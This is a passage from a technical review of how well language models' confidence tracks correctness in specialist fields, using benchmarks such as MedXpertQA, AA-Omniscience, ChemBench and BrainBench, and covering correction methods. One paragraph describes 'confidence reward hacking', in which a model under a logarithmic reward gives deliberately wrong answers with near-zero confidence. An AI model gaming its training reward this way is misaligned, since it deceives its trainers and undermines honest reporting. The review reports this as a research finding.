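| Before the filter | 450 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 0.77 |
| After the filter | 50 | 50 | 200 | 300 | 0.53 |

On the remaining questions, confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. This effect should be weaker for models that make different mistakes from the models used in the filter, as with the overconfidence gap on Humanity's Last Exam. Zuo and colleagues also kept questions that people found hard, and used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write extra wrong options. They described Qwen2.5-32B's score on the reasoning questions as nearly equivalent to random selection, so She and colleagues' main model was a poor choice for measuring how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones on this set.

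Selecting questions by difficulty can produce a similar collapse without specialist medical questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured token probability in seven models on English MMLU questions and their translations into 16 African languages. In English, the average AUROC was 0.82 on all the questions but 0.54 on the hardest tenth, based on how often up to 5,226 other models got them wrong. Randomly discarding right answers until accuracy fell to its level in the African languages left the AUROC almost unchanged. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't weaken the ranking, which depends on which right answers remain.

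However, confidence can still separate right from wrong answers on difficult or specialist questions. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. In rheumatology, Madrid-García and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.811 for a model called Microsoft-Decision-1, although it was badly overconfident.

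### Different signals

The two medical studies also measured different things. She and colleagues relied mainly on letter probabilities, while most of Kapikiran and colleagues' methods had the model judge written answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) argues that token probability is a valid signal when the answer is a single letter, but reflects fluency more than correctness when the model writes its own answer. Kapikiran and colleagues' results only partly fit this, because length-corrected token probability did better than P(True) on MedMCQA. Medical answers are often just a drug or disease name, which may leave less room for differences in wording.

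Agreement between sampled answers can be misleading on multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 gave confident wrong answers to 28% of its GPQA cases for every researcher who ran them. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, since the models chose D too rarely whatever it contained. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options between samples and found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers well in most clinical specialties. She et al. don't mention shuffling, and five samples allow only a few levels of agreement.

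### An experiment that would decide

The matched comparison needed to separate difficulty from expertise in the overconfidence gap could, with some additions, also test whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The specialist questions should be a random sample of board-exam questions, drawn before any filtering by model performance. Each question would appear with four options, with ten, and with none. Researchers would exclude questions that can't be answered without their options, and someone other than the tested models would grade the free answers. They would collect letter probabilities for the two multiple-choice forms, and P(True) and stated confidence for all three.

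They would then compute AUROC separately within bands of equal difficulty, as Grimbly did across languages, and average the bands. The comparison needs to be fixed in advance because the choice changed Grimbly's results. Matching the English questions to the accuracy in the African languages brought the difference in AUROC close to zero, whereas comparing questions of equal English difficulty left 54% to 91% of the difference. Another possibility is meta-d′, a measure from psychology that *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes as the standard one. It uses the same units as task performance to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, so the two can be compared.

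The sample must be large enough to give a precise estimate. For a model with 15% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.057 with 200 questions and 0.016 with all 2,450 text questions in MedXpertQA's test set. A strong model that gets about half the questions right would need only around 830 for a standard error of 0.02.

If the AUROC on specialist questions recovers when the answer options are removed, lucky guesses and misleading options caused much of the collapse. If the AUROC is normal on unfiltered board questions but low on MedXpertQA, the cause is the way MedXpertQA's questions were filtered. If the AUROC is still lower on specialist questions than on general ones of the same difficulty, with the same format and confidence signal, then models are worse at recognizing their mistakes in specialist subjects.

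## How does the conclusion change from one field to another?

Most of the specialist questions discussed so far come from medicine or from exams that mix many subjects, so the same results may not hold in a particular field such as law or engineering. The simplest check would be a single test that covers several professions, and Jackson and colleagues built one called AA-Omniscience. The original November 2025 version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

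An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, and trial runs on models from many developers helped remove easy ones. Most answers are a name, a date or a number, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't look anything up.

### Declining to answer and being calibrated

Suppose a model gets $c$ questions right, $p$ partly right and $i$ wrong, and declines to answer $a$. AA-Omniscience reports two main figures besides accuracy:

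$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index uses abstention scoring with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right.

In the original test, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, but its hallucination rate was 48%, according to Jackson and colleagues' launch announcement. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models, at 4.8.

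Artificial Analysis (2026) has since released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and revises faulty ones. It has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 68% understates the progress since 2025.

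The published figures are enough to work out how often several models were right, wrong or neither:

| Model | Version | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 54 |
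| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 93 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when the two models answered, they were right about equally often. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate of all, must also decline many questions, because its index is no higher than Claude Fable 5.1's 46, which means it got at most about 48% of them right.

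The hallucination rate therefore mainly measures how willing a model is to abstain, and it can vary widely without any change in calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on 40 questions and 0.2 on another 60. If it answers all of them, it gets 48 right and 52 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it answers only the first 40, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong, and the rate is 4/64, or about 6%. The rate also falls when a model declines questions it would have got right, because declined questions count in the denominator.

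AA-Omniscience collects no confidence numbers, so nobody can compute a calibration error from its results. Its prompt also doesn't state the size of the penalty for wrong answers, so a model that answers at 30% confidence may be badly calibrated, or it may have accurate confidence and a low threshold for answering.

### Three leaders in six domains

No model came first in every domain of the original test. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Lower positions also varied by domain, with Grok 4 Fast sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

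Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model for their own field, not by its overall rank. But some of the leads may be due to chance. A domain has 1,000 questions on average, which gives the index a standard error of about 2.6 points. A single topic has about 143 questions and a standard error of nearly 7 points. The three domain leaders were also the only models with an overall index above zero, so they were less than 5 points apart overall.

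The domain results also don't show which fields are hardest for models, because Artificial Analysis publishes them, for both versions, as a colour chart scaled from the worst model to the best within each domain. A lawyer can see which model does best on legal questions, but not whether models are less reliable in law than in health.

### Four signals on seven sets of science questions

How well calibrated models appear in a field also depends on how a study measures confidence, because the measures don't all vary with subject matter in the same way. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared confidence measures on seven question sets, counting the easy and hard parts of ARC as one, in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, the latest version of their benchmark. The sets range from school science and simple arithmetic to GPQA and SciBench, a set of college-level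 calculation problems. Up to 20 open models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Twelve models then wrote 685,000 longer answers, and the researchers applied four confidence measures to those same answers.

Letter probabilities had a much higher ECE on both GPQA and GSM8K than on MMLU. GSM8K is grade-school arithmetic, so the higher ECE on GPQA may not be an effect of expertise. The chat models had to give the letter without any working, which is difficult for any problem that takes several steps, so the number of steps could explain the result on both sets.

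Stated confidence on the longer answers was mostly high and had no visible relation to accuracy in any of the chat models. It was somewhat more informative in the gpt-oss reasoning models, most noticeably on GPQA and SciBench, the two hardest sets. P(True) bunched near the ends of the scale in most models and did not track accuracy.

The third measure, *claim-conditioned probability*, scores each token by whether the model's likely alternatives would contradict the sentence, then multiplies the scores. It failed because the product shrinks as answers get longer. The average answer had 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If each token scored 0.999, the whole answer would have a confidence of 0.75 on SVAMP and 0.09 on GPQA. A study using this measure would therefore show models losing confidence on graduate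 science even if they were equally sure of every step.

Only sampling agreement, measured across ten runs of each prompt, worked well. Accuracy was higher when agreement was higher on both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic sets. Answers varied more on GPQA and SciBench, as expected if those questions are harder.

This is encouraging for specialist questions, but the multiple-choice task was easier than it looks. The models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect instead of choosing one, so a model that rejected all of them would be right three times out of four. Good calibration on these judgements doesn't guarantee good calibration on the final choice. Müller and colleagues also summarize each signal by correlating confidence with accuracy across bins. They give every non-empty bin equal weight, so a bin with five answers counts as much as one with five thousand.

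The result also differs from that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that working through mathematics step by step made sampling agreement underconfident in base models. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this part of their study, so post-training may account for the difference. They also report results by question set, not by subject, so their benchmark can't show whether models are better calibrated in physics than in chemistry.

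### Chemistry

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) introduced ChemBench, which has 2,788 questions from university exams, chemical databases and the researchers themselves. At least two scientists reviewed each question, in addition to the person who prepared it. Nineteen chemists also answered questions from a 236-question subset, some of them with the help of web search. The best model, o1-preview, got almost twice as many right as the best chemist, but Mirza and colleagues found that models made overconfident predictions.

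Accuracy varied widely between chemistry tasks. Models did well in general and technical chemistry but poorly in analytical chemistry and on toxicity and safety. When asked how many signals a molecule would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, o1-preview was right only 22% of the time. The question requires working out the molecule's symmetry, which the models had to do from a line of text, whereas the chemists saw a drawing.

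Results differed even within chemical safety. Overall scores were low, but on questions from a German certification exam on restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. A model that always stated 80% confidence would be overconfident by 9 points at 71% accuracy and by 58 points at 22%. A chemistry study could report either gap, depending on where its questions came from.

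The exam result also shows why human experts' scores don't reliably predict how hard a question is for a model. Few chemists memorize the wording of regulations, but a model may have seen such text in training. *ChemInsight* (2026), a newer chemistry benchmark, reports consistently low scores even though eight of the models it tested were recent reasoning models. It measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether their calibration has improved.

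### Neuroscience

The most favourable result in a research field comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each of the 200 cases pairs an original abstract with a version that has a changed result, and the task is to pick the original. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Among the fifth of experts who rated their expertise on a case highest, accuracy was 66.2%.

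*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model and equals 1 divided by the length-corrected token probability. Each model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, and its confidence was the difference between the two perplexities. The neuroscientists rated their own confidence. In both groups, more confident choices were more likely to be right.

Luo and colleagues describe this as calibration, but the finding is about discrimination, because a difference in perplexity is not a probability. The human experts made 1,011 choices, about six each, which is far too few to measure one person's calibration. The pattern in their results could arise partly because people who know more are more confident, even if each of them is poor at telling their own good guesses from their bad ones.

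Confidence may have worked here, after failing on some other expert questions, because this test differs from MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam in several ways. It has two options instead of ten or none, and comparing two nearly identical texts removes much of the effect of wording. Nobody removed the cases that models could answer. Luo and colleagues also included base models, which scored higher than their chat versions.

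Models and experts found different cases difficult. The correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between pairs of models, but only 0.15 between models and people. Comparing several models would therefore reveal few of the mistakes they share, while a neuroscientist's doubts might reveal more. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* builds on this by combining human and machine judgements, weighted by confidence, on 100 BrainBench cases that GPT-4 wrote.

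### Law, finance and forecasts

A legal question often has no single answer until it specifies a court and a date. A draft question in AA-Omniscience asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, meaning how far a party is liable for unlikely losses. The final version asks which *Privy Council* case *from 2020* addressed it. *Hadley v Baxendale*, the standard English case from 1854, would be a good answer to the draft but a wrong answer to the final version. Most of AA-Omniscience's sources come from English-speaking countries, so its legal results may not apply to other legal systems.

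AA-Omniscience tests only recall, which differs from applying the law to a client's situation. One example question in its grading instructions is which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas case, a fact that a practising lawyer would look up. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) published an early study of the false statements that models make about the law, *Large Legal Fictions*, and released their data so that others could test later models.

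*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) examines legal conclusions. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the study counted the share of all cases in which a model was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10:

$$\text{high-confidence error rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,\text{answer } i \text{ is wrong and its confidence} \ge 9\,]$$

According to the study, there is a pronounced pattern of such errors, but their rate is not an estimate of calibration. If a confidence score of 9 out of 10 means 90%, a model that always gives a 9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its error rate on this measure is 10%. A model that always gives an 8 and is right half the time has a rate of zero, even though it is overconfident by 30 points. A law firm can use the rate to estimate how many confident mistakes will reach its lawyers, but the rate can't show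 whether models are worse calibrated in law than in other fields.

Evidence from finance and engineering is more limited. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) covers models that read financial charts and documents, so a mistake may come from misreading an axis rather than from not knowing finance. Engineering is hard to isolate because AA-Omniscience combines it with science and mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam has few engineering questions.

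Much business work also involves questions that nobody can answer yet. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.120. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had similar accuracy but an ECE of 0.395. Its Brier score works out to about 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

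The study concludes that extended reasoning damaged calibration, but a comparison of models from different developers can't establish that. Michael and colleagues found the opposite effect with LifeEval, where a model can work out the probabilities from public life tables. Most market questions have no such table, and longer reasoning may only produce a more persuasive case for one outcome.

### Field or type of question?

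Many of these differences seem to depend less on the field than on what the questions require. Chemistry and law both include facts that can only be recalled and problems that take several steps. Artificial Analysis has made it easier to separate recall from reasoning with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. So far it scores only accuracy on this set. Collecting the models' confidence as well would show whether they are more overconfident on one half than on the other.

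Fields also differ in how their knowledge is published. Mirza and colleagues found that models lacked many chemical facts, and that a system that searched scientific papers did not fix this. They think this is because the facts are in specialist databases, which the chemists had consulted. BrainBench tests a different kind of knowledge. Models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have used the background and methods as well. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store scientific articles as general patterns. A pattern that recurs across thousands of papers can make a result seem more or less likely, which gives models a basis for their confidence that they lack for a melting point recorded in one database.

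School-leaving knowledge has the widest coverage. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported the lowest levels of uncertainty, and accuracy fell steadily as reported uncertainty rose. The study calls this good calibration, but levels of uncertainty are not probabilities, so the evidence again concerns ranking. The exams cover many subjects, but at a level that textbooks and exam guides explain repeatedly.

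### How averages hide opposite errors

An average over several fields can look good when none of the fields does. Michael and colleagues' results provide a real example, although their tests don't require professional knowledge. Their 11 models had almost the same average confidence on reading questions as on logic puzzles, but were far more accurate on the reading questions. Mixing the two in different proportions would give:

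| Share of reading questions | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12 |
| Two-thirds | 82.7 | 82.5 | 0 |
| Half | 83.0 | 76.5 | +7 |
| One-third | 83.3 | 70.5 | +13 |
| None | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25 |

The overall result depends on the proportions of question types the examiner chooses. If two-thirds of a test were reading questions, the models would appear almost perfectly calibrated, even though they are underconfident on one part and very overconfident on the other.

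ECE does not prevent this kind of cancelling, because opposite errors can share a bin, as in the earlier example of familiar and rare material. If field $k$ has $N_k$ of the $N$ answers and every field uses the same bins,

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\text{ECE}_k$$

A mixed exam's ECE equals the average of its fields' ECEs only if the fields' errors never point in opposite directions within a bin. Otherwise it is lower, because some of the errors cancel. Averaging the fields' ECEs avoids the cancelling but still doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each field, so a chemist who should trust the model more and a lawyer who should trust it less could see the same figure.

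Reporting each field separately, with the sign of its gap, solves both problems but requires many more questions. The same applies to specialties within a profession, such as medicine. With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, a field's gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The gaps of two such fields would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions per field, about 3.5 points would be enough.

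## Can calibration learned on general questions be carried into a specialist field, or repaired there?

If a model is overconfident in some field, an engineer can rescale its confidence, train it to state its confidence more accurately, or have it return a set of possible answers. All three methods need questions with known answers. Expert-marked questions are expensive, so researchers mostly use general ones. Specialists therefore need to know whether a method still works in a field it wasn't fitted to.

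### Rescaling with a temperature

A model gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities. *Temperature scaling*, the correction that Kadavath and colleagues applied to their RLHF models, divides every score by the same number $\tau$ first:

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The engineer chooses the $\tau$ that gives the right answers to a set of marked questions the highest probability overall. If the confidence is a single probability $p$ that an answer is correct, the rescaled value $p'$ satisfies

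$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier example of familiar and rare material, answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right 70% of the time on the mixed test and 55% of the time on the specialist one. A temperature of 2.6 lowers that confidence to 0.7, which is correct for the mixed test but still overconfident by 15 points on the specialist test. Correcting the specialist test would take a temperature of about 11.

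Changing the temperature cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so on an exam where the model gets 15% right, a confidence of 0.9 will stay at least 35 points too high. Adding a constant to the right-hand side of the formula removes this limit. But with or without the constant, a higher $p$ always gives a higher $p'$, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same.

(With more than two options, the order of different questions can change a little. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 on one question, while on another the top option has 0.58 and the other three have 0.14 each. A temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.40, which reverses their order.)

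Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature transfers. They fitted it on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and applied it to a pool of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and two school science sets. They also proposed a training method, CALM, which has two levels. The inner level trains the model to give the right responses, using adjustable temperatures and offsets for individual tokens. The outer level chooses those adjustments to make the model's probabilities as even as possible on other inputs, for which it needs no answers. The table gives ECE on the multiple-choice pool:

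| Model | No correction | Temperature from general instructions | CALM from general instructions | Temperature from the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on general instructions worsened calibration in two of the four models. CALM improved calibration in all four, although Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. But a single temperature fitted on questions from the same pool calibrated every model better than CALM did, so the choice of questions mattered more than the method.

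CALM's outer level can only push towards lower confidence, because it doesn't measure how often the model is right. That suits overconfident models, but it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse. The experiment also doesn't show whether CALM works on expert questions, since the pool mixes medical entrance exams with school science and Jin and colleagues report only the combined error. In a second test, they trained on PopQA and measured sampling agreement on TriviaQA. Average ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.067, but both datasets consist of general-knowledge questions.

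### Training on marked answers

Engineers can also train a model to predict whether its answers are right, using many of its own answers marked right or wrong. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) for six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and adding more beyond 5,000 brought only small gains.

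The training included a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. With the penalty, average ECE was 0.108 and average AUROC was 0.716. Without it, they were 0.299 and 0.702, so the penalty mainly helped keep confidence close to actual accuracy.

The trained confidence transferred fairly well to new subjects. The training questions included almost no social science, but the results on MMLU were similar for social science and other broad groups of subjects. Confidence transferred less well from multiple-choice questions to written answers than in the other direction. MMLU contains some professional law and medicine, but results averaged over broad groups can't show how well the method works in those two fields.

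Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that the method would transfer to a narrow specialty. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so that the model could learn only which kinds of question models tend to get wrong. It still did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than with the real answers. The model therefore learns partly which topics are difficult, and that may be of little use in a specialty missing from the training questions.

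### Training towards a target confidence

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, introduced CogAlign, which trains a model to state a target confidence for each question. To calculate the target, they sample ten answers. Let $s$ be the share that are right, $u$ the share that say "I don't know", and $e$ the semantic entropy of the errors, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The target is

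$$T = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)(1-e) & \text{if } s = 0 \\ s + 0.25\,(1-s)\,e & \text{if } s > 0 \end{cases}$$

For $s > 0$, the entropy also counts "I don't know" as one kind of error. If all ten answers are wrong in the same way, the target $T$ is 0.25, because the model is confident in a false answer. The target is meant to reflect the model's internal state rather than its chance of being right. $T$ is never below $s$, so a model that matched it exactly would tend to be overconfident. Even so, this target produced a lower ECE on the training domains than $s$ alone.

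They trained two models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and tested them on four other sets. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

| Question set | Llama 3 8B, ECE | Llama 3 8B, AUROC | Mistral 7B, ECE | Mistral 7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 0.265 → 0.075 | 0.594 → 0.642 | 0.273 → 0.078 | 0.610 → 0.727 |
| ScienceQA | 0.228 → 0.063 | 0.552 → 0.704 | 0.193 → 0.062 | 0.596 → 0.734 |
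| SportQA | 0.407 → 0.140 | 0.549 → 0.672 | 0.312 → 0.049 | 0.576 → 0.734 |
| StrategyQA | 0.254 → 0.033 | 0.582 → 0.641 | 0.225 → 0.070 | 0.550 → 0.638 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.211 → 0.026 | 0.553 → 0.599 | 0.206 → 0.062 | 0.560 → 0.662 |

This is the best evidence here that training on general questions can improve both calibration and ranking elsewhere. But the new sets cover school science, sport and general reasoning, and none is truly expert-level. They were also about as hard as the training questions, since the trained models got 59% to 79% right on them, compared with about 70% on the training domains. The largest remaining calibration error, 0.140, was for the model and set with the lowest accuracy.

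### Rewarding honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to a model that states its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on questions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

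$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - p\,(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

This is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

Not every proper scoring rule works this way. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model that gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right, $p$, has an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero does better, with a reward of about 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen in practice. The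 risk would be especially high on expert questions, where a model's chance of being right is often below 0.65, but the paper's experiments used only mathematics and questions about supplied texts.

Tan and colleagues also proved which rewards are safe, and connected them to the abstention scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Averaging the abstention score over all thresholds $t$ gives a safe reward, and weighting each threshold by $2(1-t)$ gives the Brier-based reward above.

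Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for calibration on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.03. On six other sets, average ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.21 and average AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, raised average ECE on those six sets to 0.46. GPQA was one of the six, but the average also includes trivia and school arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about calibration on graduate-level science.

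Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report GPQA separately. Their models state one confidence in the reasoning and another in the answer. The reward is the one above minus an extra penalty, which is $0.4$ times the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and $0.15$ times the square of the reasoning confidence if it is wrong. The extra penalty makes the rule slightly improper, since the best answer confidence is now up to about 3 points below the true probability. They trained three models on mathematics problems:

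| Model | ECE on new problems from the training set | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 → 0.06 | 37 → 38 | 0.52 → 0.17 | 0.54 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 → 0.03 | 54 → 56 | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.63 → 0.64 |
| Llama 8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 0.67 → 0.08 | 67 → 58 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Calibration improved a lot on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions that the models had not trained on. The ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed in the two Qwen models and improved somewhat in the Llama model, which lost 9 points of accuracy. Only Qwen3-8B had a better Brier score on GPQA than it would have got by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

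The other results suggest how calibration can improve without better ranking. Adding ECE to accuracy, or subtracting it where the model was underconfident, gives an estimate of average confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B after training, this was about 64% on GSM8K, 55% on GPQA and 56% on SimpleQA, compared with accuracy of 89%, 38% and 13%. The model had mostly learned to state moderate confidence everywhere, which looks well calibrated wherever it gets a little over half the answers right. Qwen3-8B varied its confidence more, averaging about 94% on GSM8K and 46% on SimpleQA, but it got only 11% of the SimpleQA questions right.

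Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the confidence scores among the answers of their trained Qwen2.5-7B. Across the six datasets outside mathematics, ECE was 0.16 with the real scores and 0.19 with the shuffled ones, compared with 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on which answer got which score.

Medical images give a similar result. *Just how sure are you?* describes training two small models with a Brier-based loss on fairly easy medical-image questions, then testing them on the image questions in MedXpertQA. ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184 for MedGemma-4B and from 0.790 to 0.314 for Qwen2-VL-7B, but AUROC stayed at about 0.5 for both. Part of the loss pulls confidence towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence on any exam where the model gets most questions wrong. Both models' Brier scores, 0.257 and 0.278, were slightly worse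 than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence.

GPQA and MedXpertQA are the only clearly expert-level targets in these transfer tests. On both, training on other data reduced overconfidence but mostly didn't make confidence scores more useful for identifying wrong answers, much like the failed corrections of She and colleagues' margin. Low accuracy on MedXpertQA limits the AUROC achievable there, but Qwen3-8B answered more than half of the GPQA questions correctly.

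### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses the model's confidence scores, without adjusting them, to choose a set of answers. Suppose an engineer has 99 questions with known answers and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The engineer records the model's confidence in the right answer to each question and uses the tenth-lowest value as the cut-off. For a new question, the set contains every answer with at least that much confidence.

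If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its right answer is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100. Its chance of falling below the cut-off is therefore at most 10 in 100. In general, for $n$ marked questions and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th lowest value, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, and

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

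The model doesn't need to be well calibrated, but if its confidence is uninformative, the sets become large, and a set containing nearly every option is of little use to the user.

The guarantee holds on average over questions like the marked ones. Suppose that 80% of these concern common conditions, where the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and 20% concern rare ones, where they contain it 70% of the time. The average is 90%. In a specialist clinic where 60% of the questions concern rare conditions, the same model and cut-off would achieve only 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Harder questions within each group would lower the figure further. Under domain shift, the right answer to a new question is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order, so the guarantee no longer holds. Users can't tell this from the output, because the sets look the same as before.

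An engineer who knows the new mix of questions can reweight the marked ones to match it, but that doesn't help if the questions within a group have changed. Choosing the cut-off using marked questions from the clinic is safer.

### Checking calibration in one's own field

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction work best with questions from the field where people will use the model, as does any test of their success. A hospital department or an engineering firm can collect such questions itself.

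The questions should be a random sample of those people really ask, in their original wording, and the model should have its usual prompt, documents and search tools. Questions from complaints would make the model look worse than it is, while exam questions would add answer options that real users don't provide. The sample should also include questions the model declined, since a model can look well calibrated by answering only the easy ones.

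Experts then write the answers. Two of them should work independently, without seeing the model's answer, and then discuss any disagreements, because errors in the answer key make good models look overconfident. They should decide in advance how specific an answer has to be. In some fields the correct answer is known only later, for example from a biopsy. Keeping only the cases that had a biopsy would bias the sample towards those a doctor found worrying.

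To find how many answers the check needs, take those with a confidence near 0.9. If their true accuracy is $a$, the number needed to estimate it to within $d$, in 19 samples out of 20, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, a\,(1-a)}{d^2}$$

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 answers.

| True accuracy | Answers needed, within 5 points | Answers needed, within 3 points |
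|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | 384 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 |

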